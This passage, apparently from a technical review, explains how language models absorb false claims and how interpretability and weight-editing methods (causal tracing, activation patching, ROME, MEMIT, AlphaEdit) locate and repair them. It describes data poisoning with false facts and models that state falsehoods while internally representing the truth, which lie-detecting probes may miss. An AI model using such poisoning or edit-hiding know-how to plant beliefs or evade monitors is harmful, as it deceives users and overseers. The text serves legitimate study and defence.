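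How a model learns a falsehood can affect whether it keeps the right answer. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on false versions of 12 facts, one at a time. For each fact, they generated one set of answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and another by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before training, so the Qwen model saw only questions and answers.

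They measured how much of the original belief survived by comparing the probe's scores for the two versions:

surviving belief = (average for the true version − average for the false version) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A positive value means the probe still ranks the truth higher. All of the models stated the falsehood. Most of those trained on the coherent stories had a negative value, so they represented the false version as truer. Those trained on answers from models told to assert the falsehood usually kept more of the original belief.

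Models that stated a falsehood while still representing the truth also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. Among the models trained on instructed answers, the correlation between surviving belief in the truth and harmful answers was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Training on the coherent stories caused less of this misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With only 12 facts, the experiment can't establish that a conflict between what a model states and what it represents causes the harm, but it is a reason to check for such a conflict.

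Different tests can give different results on whether a model retains the right answer. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on increasingly wrong answers in subjects such as mathematics and cooking. The models then wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The probe, however, became worse at telling true answers from false ones. Anyone claiming that a model "still knows the truth" should therefore say which test they are relying on.

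### What a reading implies for repair

If the probe and the output probabilities both favour "no harm", the model probably still has the right answer, but something is stopping it from giving that answer. The cause might be the wording of the question, pressure from the user, a character the model is playing, or a badly placed cut-off between answers. It makes sense to test for these before changing any weights, and a repair may only need to make the model use the answer it already has.

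If the model represents the arthritis claim as true, a probe that monitors its answers for lies will probably not flag it. Steering the model towards what it represents as true could even make it more likely to repeat the claim. A repair has to change the stored claim or give the model enough evidence for the correct one, and it has to work in tasks that depend on the claim too.

A correction can also create the conflict that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe. If a model has learned the arthritis claim, the answer "no harm" contradicts what it has learned. Training it only to say "no harm" might leave it still representing the false claim as true, with the same risk of side effects. The researchers tested only false updates and only one type of fine-tuning, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated. One could check for it by running the original probe, without retraining it, on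 both versions of the claim before and after the repair, and by asking the repaired model questions unrelated to knuckles.

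## Locating where the claim is retrieved

A probe may show that a model represents the arthritis claim as true, but not which parts of the network make it output "arthritis", because a layer can carry information that has no effect on the answer. To find those parts, researchers change some activations while the model runs and measure how the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another.

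### Causal tracing

The best-known version for facts is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on each prompt. For the knuckle claim, the runs would be:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "Cracking your knuckles causes". The researcher records every activation and the probability of "arthritis".
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the same prompt, but the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Cracking your knuckles" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "arthritis" falls.
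3. **Restored run.** The program adds the noise again, but at one layer and one word position it puts back the activation from the clean run. The rest of the calculation continues from there.

The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position. The *total effect* is the drop in probability that the noise causes. The *indirect effect* of an activation is the part of the drop that restoring it recovers. Suppose that "arthritis" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 when one layer's activation is back in place. Then

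total effect = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

indirect effect = 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30

Restoring this activation alone recovers 55% of what the noise removed. The indirect effects of all activations need not add up to the total effect, because the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream had a large effect at the last word of the prompt in the late layers, which they expected, since the model computes its answer there. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the average effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15. The layer with the largest effect varied between facts, and choosing it separately for each fact raised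 the average effect to 11 points.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last word of the prompt. In another test, they held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then had little effect, so those layers seem to depend on later MLP layers to retrieve the fact from the subject's name. Holding the attention outputs fixed had no similar effect. These results fit the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues later described.

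Similar traces appeared in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, although the first few attention layers had a stronger effect in these models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, reports that freezing the attention outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-J left the traces unchanged. Attention therefore probably helps the model recognise the name rather than recall the fact. Other models may differ more, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at this position in models based on Qwen.

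### Choices that change the result

Activation patching results can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They built 145 pairs of prompts and patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when subjects were swapped. Across different settings, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise.

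Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to identify which of two people received an object. One attention head normally helps by detecting a repeated name. Under noise, the head mostly lost its usual attention pattern and appeared harmful on two of the three measures. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping but don't claim that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, swapping gave the sharper peak.

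For the knuckle claim, a swapped prompt could be "Straining your eyes causes", if it has the same number of tokens and the model completes it with "headaches". Patching can only detect what differs between the prompts, and both are about the body, so patching a layer that only encodes the health topic would have little effect. This helps find the claim itself, but it would hide a layer that makes "arthritis" a more likely answer to every health question.

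Researchers also have to choose how many layers to patch at once. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output did almost nothing, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers together. Their MLP peak at "layer 17" therefore covers layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda found that patching a group of layers together gives a more pronounced peak than patching them one by one and adding the effects, so a sharp peak is not evidence that one layer holds the claim.

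The choice of measure can also distort the result. Suppose only two answers are possible, and "arthritis" scores 4 points below "no harm" in the corrupted run, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. If two layers each add 2 points to the score of "arthritis", restoring either one raises its probability to 11.9%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. Restoring both raises it to 50%, a gain of about 48. The joint gain in probability is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers' effects on the score simply add up. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the gap in scores, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the answer. For a disputed claim, this means tracking the difference between the scores of "arthritis" and "no harm".

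Backup pathways cause a further problem. Suppose either of two layers can supply "arthritis" on its own. Restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in a clean run does nothing, because the other still supplies it. If the model instead needs both layers, restoring one does nothing, and corrupting either removes the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore treats restoring as a test of whether an activation is sufficient for an answer, and corrupting as a test of whether it is necessary. Since later layers can also compensate for a disabled one, an investigator should try both directions before concluding that a layer is unimportant.

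### Tracing claims learned from false text

Most tracing studies use true facts, but in *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied falsehoods that they had trained into Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They paired each question with its true answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. GPT-5 proposed the false answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. They wrote both the true and false versions of each fact as social media posts, news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and academic prose. The full collection covers 212 subjects, and they used 52 of them for training.

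The models continued pretraining on these passages alone, with false versions making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of them. In the results below, the last column gives the average score of the true answer minus that of the false one in the 3-billion-weight model.

| Share of false passages | False answers across model sizes | Score gap at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27% to 33% | −1.5 |
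| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90%. Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the models mostly replaced true answers with false ones rather than becoming less certain. The change tended to be abrupt. When all passages were false, it became visible after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each, or roughly 77 passages per fact if all facts appeared equally often.

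Churina and colleagues looked for where the false answer appears by converting the vector at the last word of the prompt into scores for the true and false answers after every layer. In the 3-billion-weight model, which has 36 layers, the false answer pulled ahead mainly in layers 25 to 36. On the cheetah question, the true answer stayed ahead until about layer 28, but by the last layer "tiger" led by 11.5 points. The pattern varied, and in one model "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9.

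The researchers also patched between models. At one layer, they replaced the poisoned model's vector at the last word of the prompt with the vector a clean model computed for the same prompt, then let the poisoned model finish. They counted a flip to the false answer as reversed if the model no longer preferred that answer. Patching worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-weight model and layers 19 to 24 of the smallest, and it reversed up to 56.8% of the flips. Patching three layers at once was not consistently better than patching the best single layer. When the researchers switched off individual attention heads, the heads with the largest effects were also in the late layers of the 3-billion-weight model, but some in the smallest model were as early as layer 1.

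The correlations reported by Churina and colleagues do not clearly support their conclusion that strongly preferred false answers are harder to reverse. The correlation between a question's original score gap and the gain from patching was −0.74 in the 3-billion-weight model and −0.58 in the smallest. If the gap is the true answer's score minus the false one's, as elsewhere in the paper, the gain tended to be largest where the false answer led by the most. But a larger lead also takes a larger gain to overturn, so the conclusion may still be right.

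The false claims also affected other tasks. Early in training, a model asked to justify its false answer that helium has atomic number 4 said that helium has four protons. Later it still gave false answers, but its explanations broke down into repetition. In Russian, the models gave the false answer less often than in English and more often gave neither the true nor the false one. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell sharply. The researchers attribute this drop to the false passages, but much of it probably came from training on such narrow text. The 3-billion-weight model dropped by 12 to 16 points on average, and a control trained on unpoisoned text dropped by 15 to 17 points in its later stages.

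### Middle layers or late layers

The late-layer result in *Layer of Truth* and the middle-layer result in the 2022 work come from different positions in the prompt, so they need not conflict. Meng and colleagues found their middle-layer effect at the last token of the subject, along with a late-layer effect at the last word of the prompt. Churina and colleagues patched only the last word, so they could not have found a site at the subject.

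A late peak at the last word is also almost inevitable. Meng and colleagues point out that restoring the final vector at that position fully restores the original answer, because the model computes its answer from that vector. Copying the vector from a clean model is a similar operation, so it should work well in the last layers wherever the falsehood is stored. Churina and colleagues treat their results as evidence about how a false belief is expressed, and don't claim to have found everything that causes it.

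Both results could therefore describe the same process. Training may have changed what the model retrieves at "knuckles" in the early and middle layers, and attention may carry "arthritis" to the last word only in the late layers. The models may also work differently, since early attention seems to matter more in Qwen. Another possibility is that continued pretraining on a few facts mostly changes the late layers, while ordinary pretraining stores a claim earlier.

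A matched control model could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could run the control and the falsely trained model on "Cracking your knuckles causes", then copy the control's activations into the other model one layer at a time, at either "knuckles" or the last word, "causes". If copying at "knuckles" in the early or middle layers restored the answer "no harm", the false training must have changed what the model retrieves about the subject. If only copying at "causes" restored it, the change would more likely be in how the model selects or outputs an answer. *Layer of Truth* did not include this test.

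### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also compare activations without knowing which claim to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed a model 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to its fine-tuning, once before it was fine-tuned and once after. They subtracted the original middle-layer activations from the new ones and averaged the differences across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

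The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the word a vector represents. Second, they added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. A model trained on false advice about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary" in the first test. In the second, it began a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

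The team tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They gave the activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. When GPT-5 could also ask each model five questions, it identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, but most of the details in only 30%. Without the activation results, it identified the broad purpose in 39% of cases and most of the details in 1%, even with 50 questions. For models trained on false facts, the broad purpose meant only the topic, so an investigator would be more likely to learn that the training was about cakes than that it gave the wrong oven temperature.

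These traces may be unusually strong because every training document is about the same subject. A model can then lower its loss by predicting text about cakes even before the input mentions them. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's component. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. Overfitting to the topic would be expected to produce this pattern.

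Adding unrelated text weakened the traces. One web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer identify the topic reliably. The added text also weakened the false belief itself in a Llama model with one billion weights, but much less in the other two models. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

A claim learned in ordinary pretraining should be much harder to find this way. Pages about knuckles are scattered among billions of others, so preparing for knuckles at the start of every text would not improve the model's predictions. There is also usually no copy of the model from just before it learned the claim. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for more broadly trained ones, and the same concern applies to *Layer of Truth*, whose models were trained only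 on passages about 52 facts. Comparing a model trained on false claims with its matched control would help, because both were trained on the same topic and much of the trace left by that topic should cancel out.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used their traces to decide which layers to edit. It seems reasonable to assume that a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found otherwise. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through its MLP layers. They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the true answer with a false one, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. They measured success as

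rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. A rise from 0.02 to 0.99 gives a score of 0.99.

If tracing showed where to edit, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

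ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, so the test with ROME may not have been informative. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most strongly related to editing success when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

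Another objection is that noise may produce a misleading trace, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise. They did not try swapping subjects, which might better predict editing success, and they tested only short English prompts on models of up to six billion weights.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then outweigh what the others contribute. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the score of "arthritis", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 6 to the score of "no harm" would change the answer without touching those layers. Hase and colleagues leave this explanation for others to test, and they find it surprising in one respect, because later layers normally depend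 on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

Tracing can still help to choose the token position. The average traces pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But to choose a layer for correcting the knuckle claim, an investigator would do better to compare the results of edits to similar claims at several layers. Even that would extrapolate from these experiments, because the edits in the main test replaced true answers with false ones.

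## Editing the weights that hold the claim

Once an investigator has chosen a layer, a *locate-and-edit method* can change that layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer about one subject. These methods treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory and change the value that the subject's key retrieves.

The simplest is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing. To make a model complete "Cracking your knuckles causes" with "no harm" instead of "arthritis", an editor would take four steps:

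1. Choose a layer. Since tracing is a poor guide to this, the editor can use a layer that has worked for other facts in the same model. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips tracing and takes the default layer from an editing library called EasyEdit.
2. Compute the key. The model reads "Cracking your knuckles" after each of 50 short random texts. The editor records the numbers that enter the matrix at "knuckles" and averages them, so that the key depends less on the surrounding words.
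3. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model predict "no harm" when it replaces the layer's output at "knuckles". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Cracking your knuckles is a", which helps to preserve the subject's general meaning. No weights change in this step.
4. Change the matrix so that the key returns the new value.

### Deriving the ROME update

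The last step has an exact solution. Let *W* be the original matrix, let *K* hold the keys already in use, one per column, and let *V* hold their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made the squared error between WK and V as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix, Ŵ, should fit these old pairs as closely as it can while returning exactly the new value *v* for the subject's key *k*:

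minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

A vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, enforces the constraint, and the condition for a minimum becomes

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first condition from this one, and writing *C* for KKᵀ, leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Requiring Ŵk = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the required change in output, *d*. The update is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C*, up to a constant that cancels out, from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives less weight in the update to directions that many other keys share.

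In a small example, the subject's key is *k* = (1, 0), the required change is *d* = (1, −1), and *C* is the identity matrix. The update is *dk*ᵀ, a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Applied to *k*, it gives (1, −1), as intended. But a second subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6 with *k*, so the update also causes an unintended shift of (0.6, −0.6) in that subject's output.

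### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes how MEMIT inserts thousands together. MEMIT does not require each new key to return its value exactly. It minimises the total squared error over the old and new pairs, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the required changes in output. C₀ is the estimated covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count. If C₀ is the identity matrix in the small example, the update is half the size of ROME's. The output for the first subject changes by only (0.5, −0.5), and the output for the second by (0.3, −0.3).

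MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then updates layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change needed, recomputes the activations, updates layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 is updated to supply the rest. Recomputing the activations lets later layers partly make up for any shortfall from earlier ones.

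### Protecting other facts

ROME and MEMIT limit the disturbance to old facts but do not rule it out. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed removing from every update the part that would affect a chosen set of keys. They take keys K₀ for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions that these keys do not use, known as the *null space*. A matrix *P* projects the update onto those directions, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and therefore

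(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

To protect the second subject in the example, AlphaEdit would subtract from *k* the part that lies along the second key:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This vector has a dot product of 0 with the second key and 0.64 with the first. Dividing by 0.64 gives the update d(1, −0.75)ᵀ, which moves the first subject by the full (1, −1) and the second by zero. But a third subject with the unprotected key (0.6, −0.8) now moves by (1.2, −1.2), twice as far as under ROME's update. Protecting some facts can therefore change others more.

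The exact result omits a term in AlphaEdit's formula that penalises large updates. With that term, the first subject would move only 39% of the way in this example. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to facts it has already edited. In a real layer, the sampled keys have at least small components in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures the size of those components, is below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate even for the facts in the sample.

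### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They use three main measures:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, given the wording used for the edit.
- The *paraphrase* score, also called generalisation, makes the same comparison with reworded prompts.
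- *Specificity* uses similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, and counts how often the old answer still beats the new one.

A specificity test for the knuckle claim could use the prompt "Injuring a joint can cause", where "arthritis" should remain more probable than "no harm". Each measure compares only two answers, so a model that ranks them at random scores about 50%.

| Source | Model and method | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity (before editing) |
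|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, ROME | One per copy | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) |
| *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* | GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% (83.5%) |
| *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* | GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |
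| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |

Single edits with ROME were much more selective than ordinary fine-tuning on the same fact. In GPT-J, fine-tuning also reached 100% efficacy but cut specificity to 10.3%. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT over many batches, but after 2,000 edits, Llama 3 ranked the wrong answer above the right one for about a third of similar subjects, compared with a tenth before editing.

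Edits in the CounterFact benchmark replace true answers with false ones. Repairing a learned false claim is the reverse, and could be easier if the model has also read the correct answer. The zsRE benchmark is closer to this task because its edits insert correct answers. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised accuracy on the edited questions from 26.4% to 96.7%, and on paraphrases from 25.8% to 89.7%. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, but Meng and colleagues consider that measure insensitive because damage is more likely among related subjects. Many of the original wrong answers may have been guesses, which could be easier to replace than a falsehood repeated on thousands of pages.

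### Damage from one edit or many

Even one edit can harm the whole model. Holmov and colleagues measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty per token on ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 18 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Single ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to more than a million, at which point the model is useless. Newer models were harmed less, with perplexity rising from 7.4 to 8.1 in a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights and from 9.5 to 9.6 in a Llama 3.2 model with three billion. Inserting 1,000 facts with MEMIT hardly affected GPT-2 XL but raised the Llama model's perplexity to 10.8.

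ROME's formula suggests that an edit could go wrong when the key is short. If the key in the small example were (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), the matrix would have to change ten times as much to produce the same output. The second subject would then shift by (6, −6). Holmov and colleagues did not test whether short keys caused the collapses they saw.

Small side effects also add up, because every edit changes the same matrices. Suppose an unrelated key has a dot product of only 0.05 with each of 2,000 edited keys, and the edits require output changes of equal size in unrelated directions. The unrelated key's output then shifts by about 0.05 × √2,000, or 2.2 times the size of one required change. In GPT-J, ROME worked well for 10 edits in sequence but began to deteriorate at 32.

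*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked GPT-J as it received one edit after another. ROME's edits always succeeded until the model suddenly broke down. MEMIT's edits sometimes failed, but the model forgot other facts more gradually, and a single bad edit was less likely to disable it. Specificity fell steadily under both methods.

### AlphaEdit on other models

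Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit preserved Llama 3's performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while other methods had brought it close to zero by 2,000. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the main editing scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models tested, about what random ranking would give. By 10,000 edits, it was still about 48% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 but had risen to 69% in Llama 3 and 98% in GPT-J. This recovery is suspicious because the edits were cumulative, so GPT-J would have had to regain thousands of facts it had apparently lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation, and the drop at 5,000 edits could be one too.

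Their other tests are better evidence that long sequences of edits harm the model. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on the academic benchmark MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its score fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at deciding which requests to refuse. Someone correcting one false claim would make far fewer edits, but a developer who patches errors as users report them could eventually make that many.

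How well the method works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights had an efficacy of 99.8% and a specificity of 80.0%, down from 84.0%. A Llama 3.2 model of the same size reached 97.5% efficacy, but its specificity fell from 87.1% to 66.5%. In Google's Gemma 2, efficacy reached only 45.3%, and accuracy on the edited zsRE questions fell from 10.9% to 0.4%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that an extra normalisation step after Gemma's MLP layers causes the poor results, because it rescales the output and so violates the method's assumption that the edit's change is added to the residual stream unaltered.

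AlphaEdit also failed on Microsoft's Phi-3, but this is little evidence against the method, because the test probably did not measure Phi-3's knowledge properly. Before any editing, the model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability in a basic check. Suresh and Hariharan tested only models from 2024 or earlier with at most eight billion weights. Research on long editing sequences continues in papers such as *LOKI* (2026), which proposes a method that adds no weights and needs no stored record of other facts.

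### When the model writes its own answer

Some tests use *teacher forcing*, which makes edits look more successful than they are. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the new answer is "no lasting harm", but the edited model would write "no known cure". It predicts "no" correctly and then "known" instead of "lasting". The test supplies "lasting" anyway, and the model may well then predict "harm" and score two tokens out of three.

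*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) replaced teacher forcing with ordinary generation, in which the model continues from its own tokens, and kept the rest of the test the same. Every editing method did worse, and the weakest methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also warns that methods scoring well under teacher forcing can do much worse in ordinary generation after large weight changes. It uses ordinary generation as a core measure of its own method.

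CounterFact's comparisons of two answers have a similar weakness, because they do not test the text the model writes. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores, yet the edited models often produced incoherent text. After they worked around a fault in the generation code, the text was still incoherent, and they could not determine whether the rest of the problem came from the code or from the editing.

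An edit may also link a subject to a word without changing what the model claims about the subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models. In one example, an edit changes the model's answer for the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed tests with negated prompts like this one on all four datasets. They also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false.

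Models may have trouble completing negated sentences even without editing, so the first test may overstate the harm from editing. But Liu and colleagues also tried negated edits. After an edit stating that the actress's language "is not English", models still tended to answer "English" when asked what her language was. If this holds for other facts, an edit based on "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" could strengthen the link between knuckles and arthritis. An editor should therefore use a positive answer such as "no harm", then test the model on the negated sentence, a true-or-false question and a free-form answer.

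### Claims that fit the method and claims that do not

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on editing concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an object. A wrong birthplace, owner or capital city fits this form. Even then, each direction needs its own edit, because correcting "Tim Cook is the CEO of" does not correct "The CEO of Apple is".

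The knuckle claim is harder to put into the form of subject, relation and object. An editor can make the action "cracking your knuckles" the subject, as *CounterMoral* does with moral judgements, with "causes" as the relation and "arthritis" as the object. But the correction is that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, and replacing "arthritis" with "no harm" is only one way to express that. The phrase "popping your finger joints" ends in different words and produces a different key, so the edit may not affect questions that use it.

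A false causal explanation is even harder to remove. Suppose a model has learned that cracking knuckles wears away cartilage and that this wear leads to arthritis. Replacing "arthritis" in one sentence leaves the explanation in place, and the model could still reach the same conclusion from it. An edit can also create new falsehoods. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. They warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible claims that have no basis in evidence.

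The bushfire story has no single object to replace. An editor could change 183 to 24, but Tian and Rizoiu traced the arson claim to the wording of the passages rather than the number. The correction has to distinguish legal action from arrests, and arson from other offences. The method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also does not cover mathematical, procedural, spatial or temporal knowledge. Fang and colleagues mention a later method, AnyEdit, designed for knowledge of any length or format. Correcting a detailed account with AlphaEdit would mean splitting it into single sentences, an approach that mostly failed when Slocum and colleagues used it to implant false accounts.

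## Whether an edit erases the old claim or hides it

Suppose an editor has used ROME to replace "arthritis" with "no harm", and the model now answers questions about knuckles correctly. The old claim may be gone from the network, or it may still be there, outweighed by a stronger signal. The usual editing tests can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the model's output, but a hidden claim could return whenever something weakens the edit.

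Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer may simply outweigh what the other layers contribute, which is one reason to suspect that edits hide claims rather than erase them.

### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov and colleagues looked for weights that all edits depend on. They made 3,000 ROME edits from CounterFact, each on its own copy of the model, which gave them 3,000 edited matrices. They then trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, and multiplied each edited matrix Ŵ by it, entry by entry:

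pruned matrix = Ŵ ⊙ mask

In the mask, a one keeps the edited weight and a zero removes it. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, and penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the weights or moved the output away from the original model's. For MEMIT, the researchers inserted 1,000 facts together and trained the mask on only one of the edited layers.

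The masks were tested on 1,700 new ROME edits and 1,000 new MEMIT edits. Before masking, the edited models ranked the original answer above the new one in at most 7.2% of cases.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer beats the new one | Top prediction matches the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
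| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The last column is usually the stricter test, but the matching word doesn't have to be the true answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so many of its matches probably involve another word, such as "the".

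The mask can't contain the recovered answers, because it only specifies which weights to remove and wasn't trained on any of the test edits. It could still be tuned to the kinds of fact involved, since the training and test edits covered the same ten relations. On ten other relations, the ROME mask still made the original answer more probable in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

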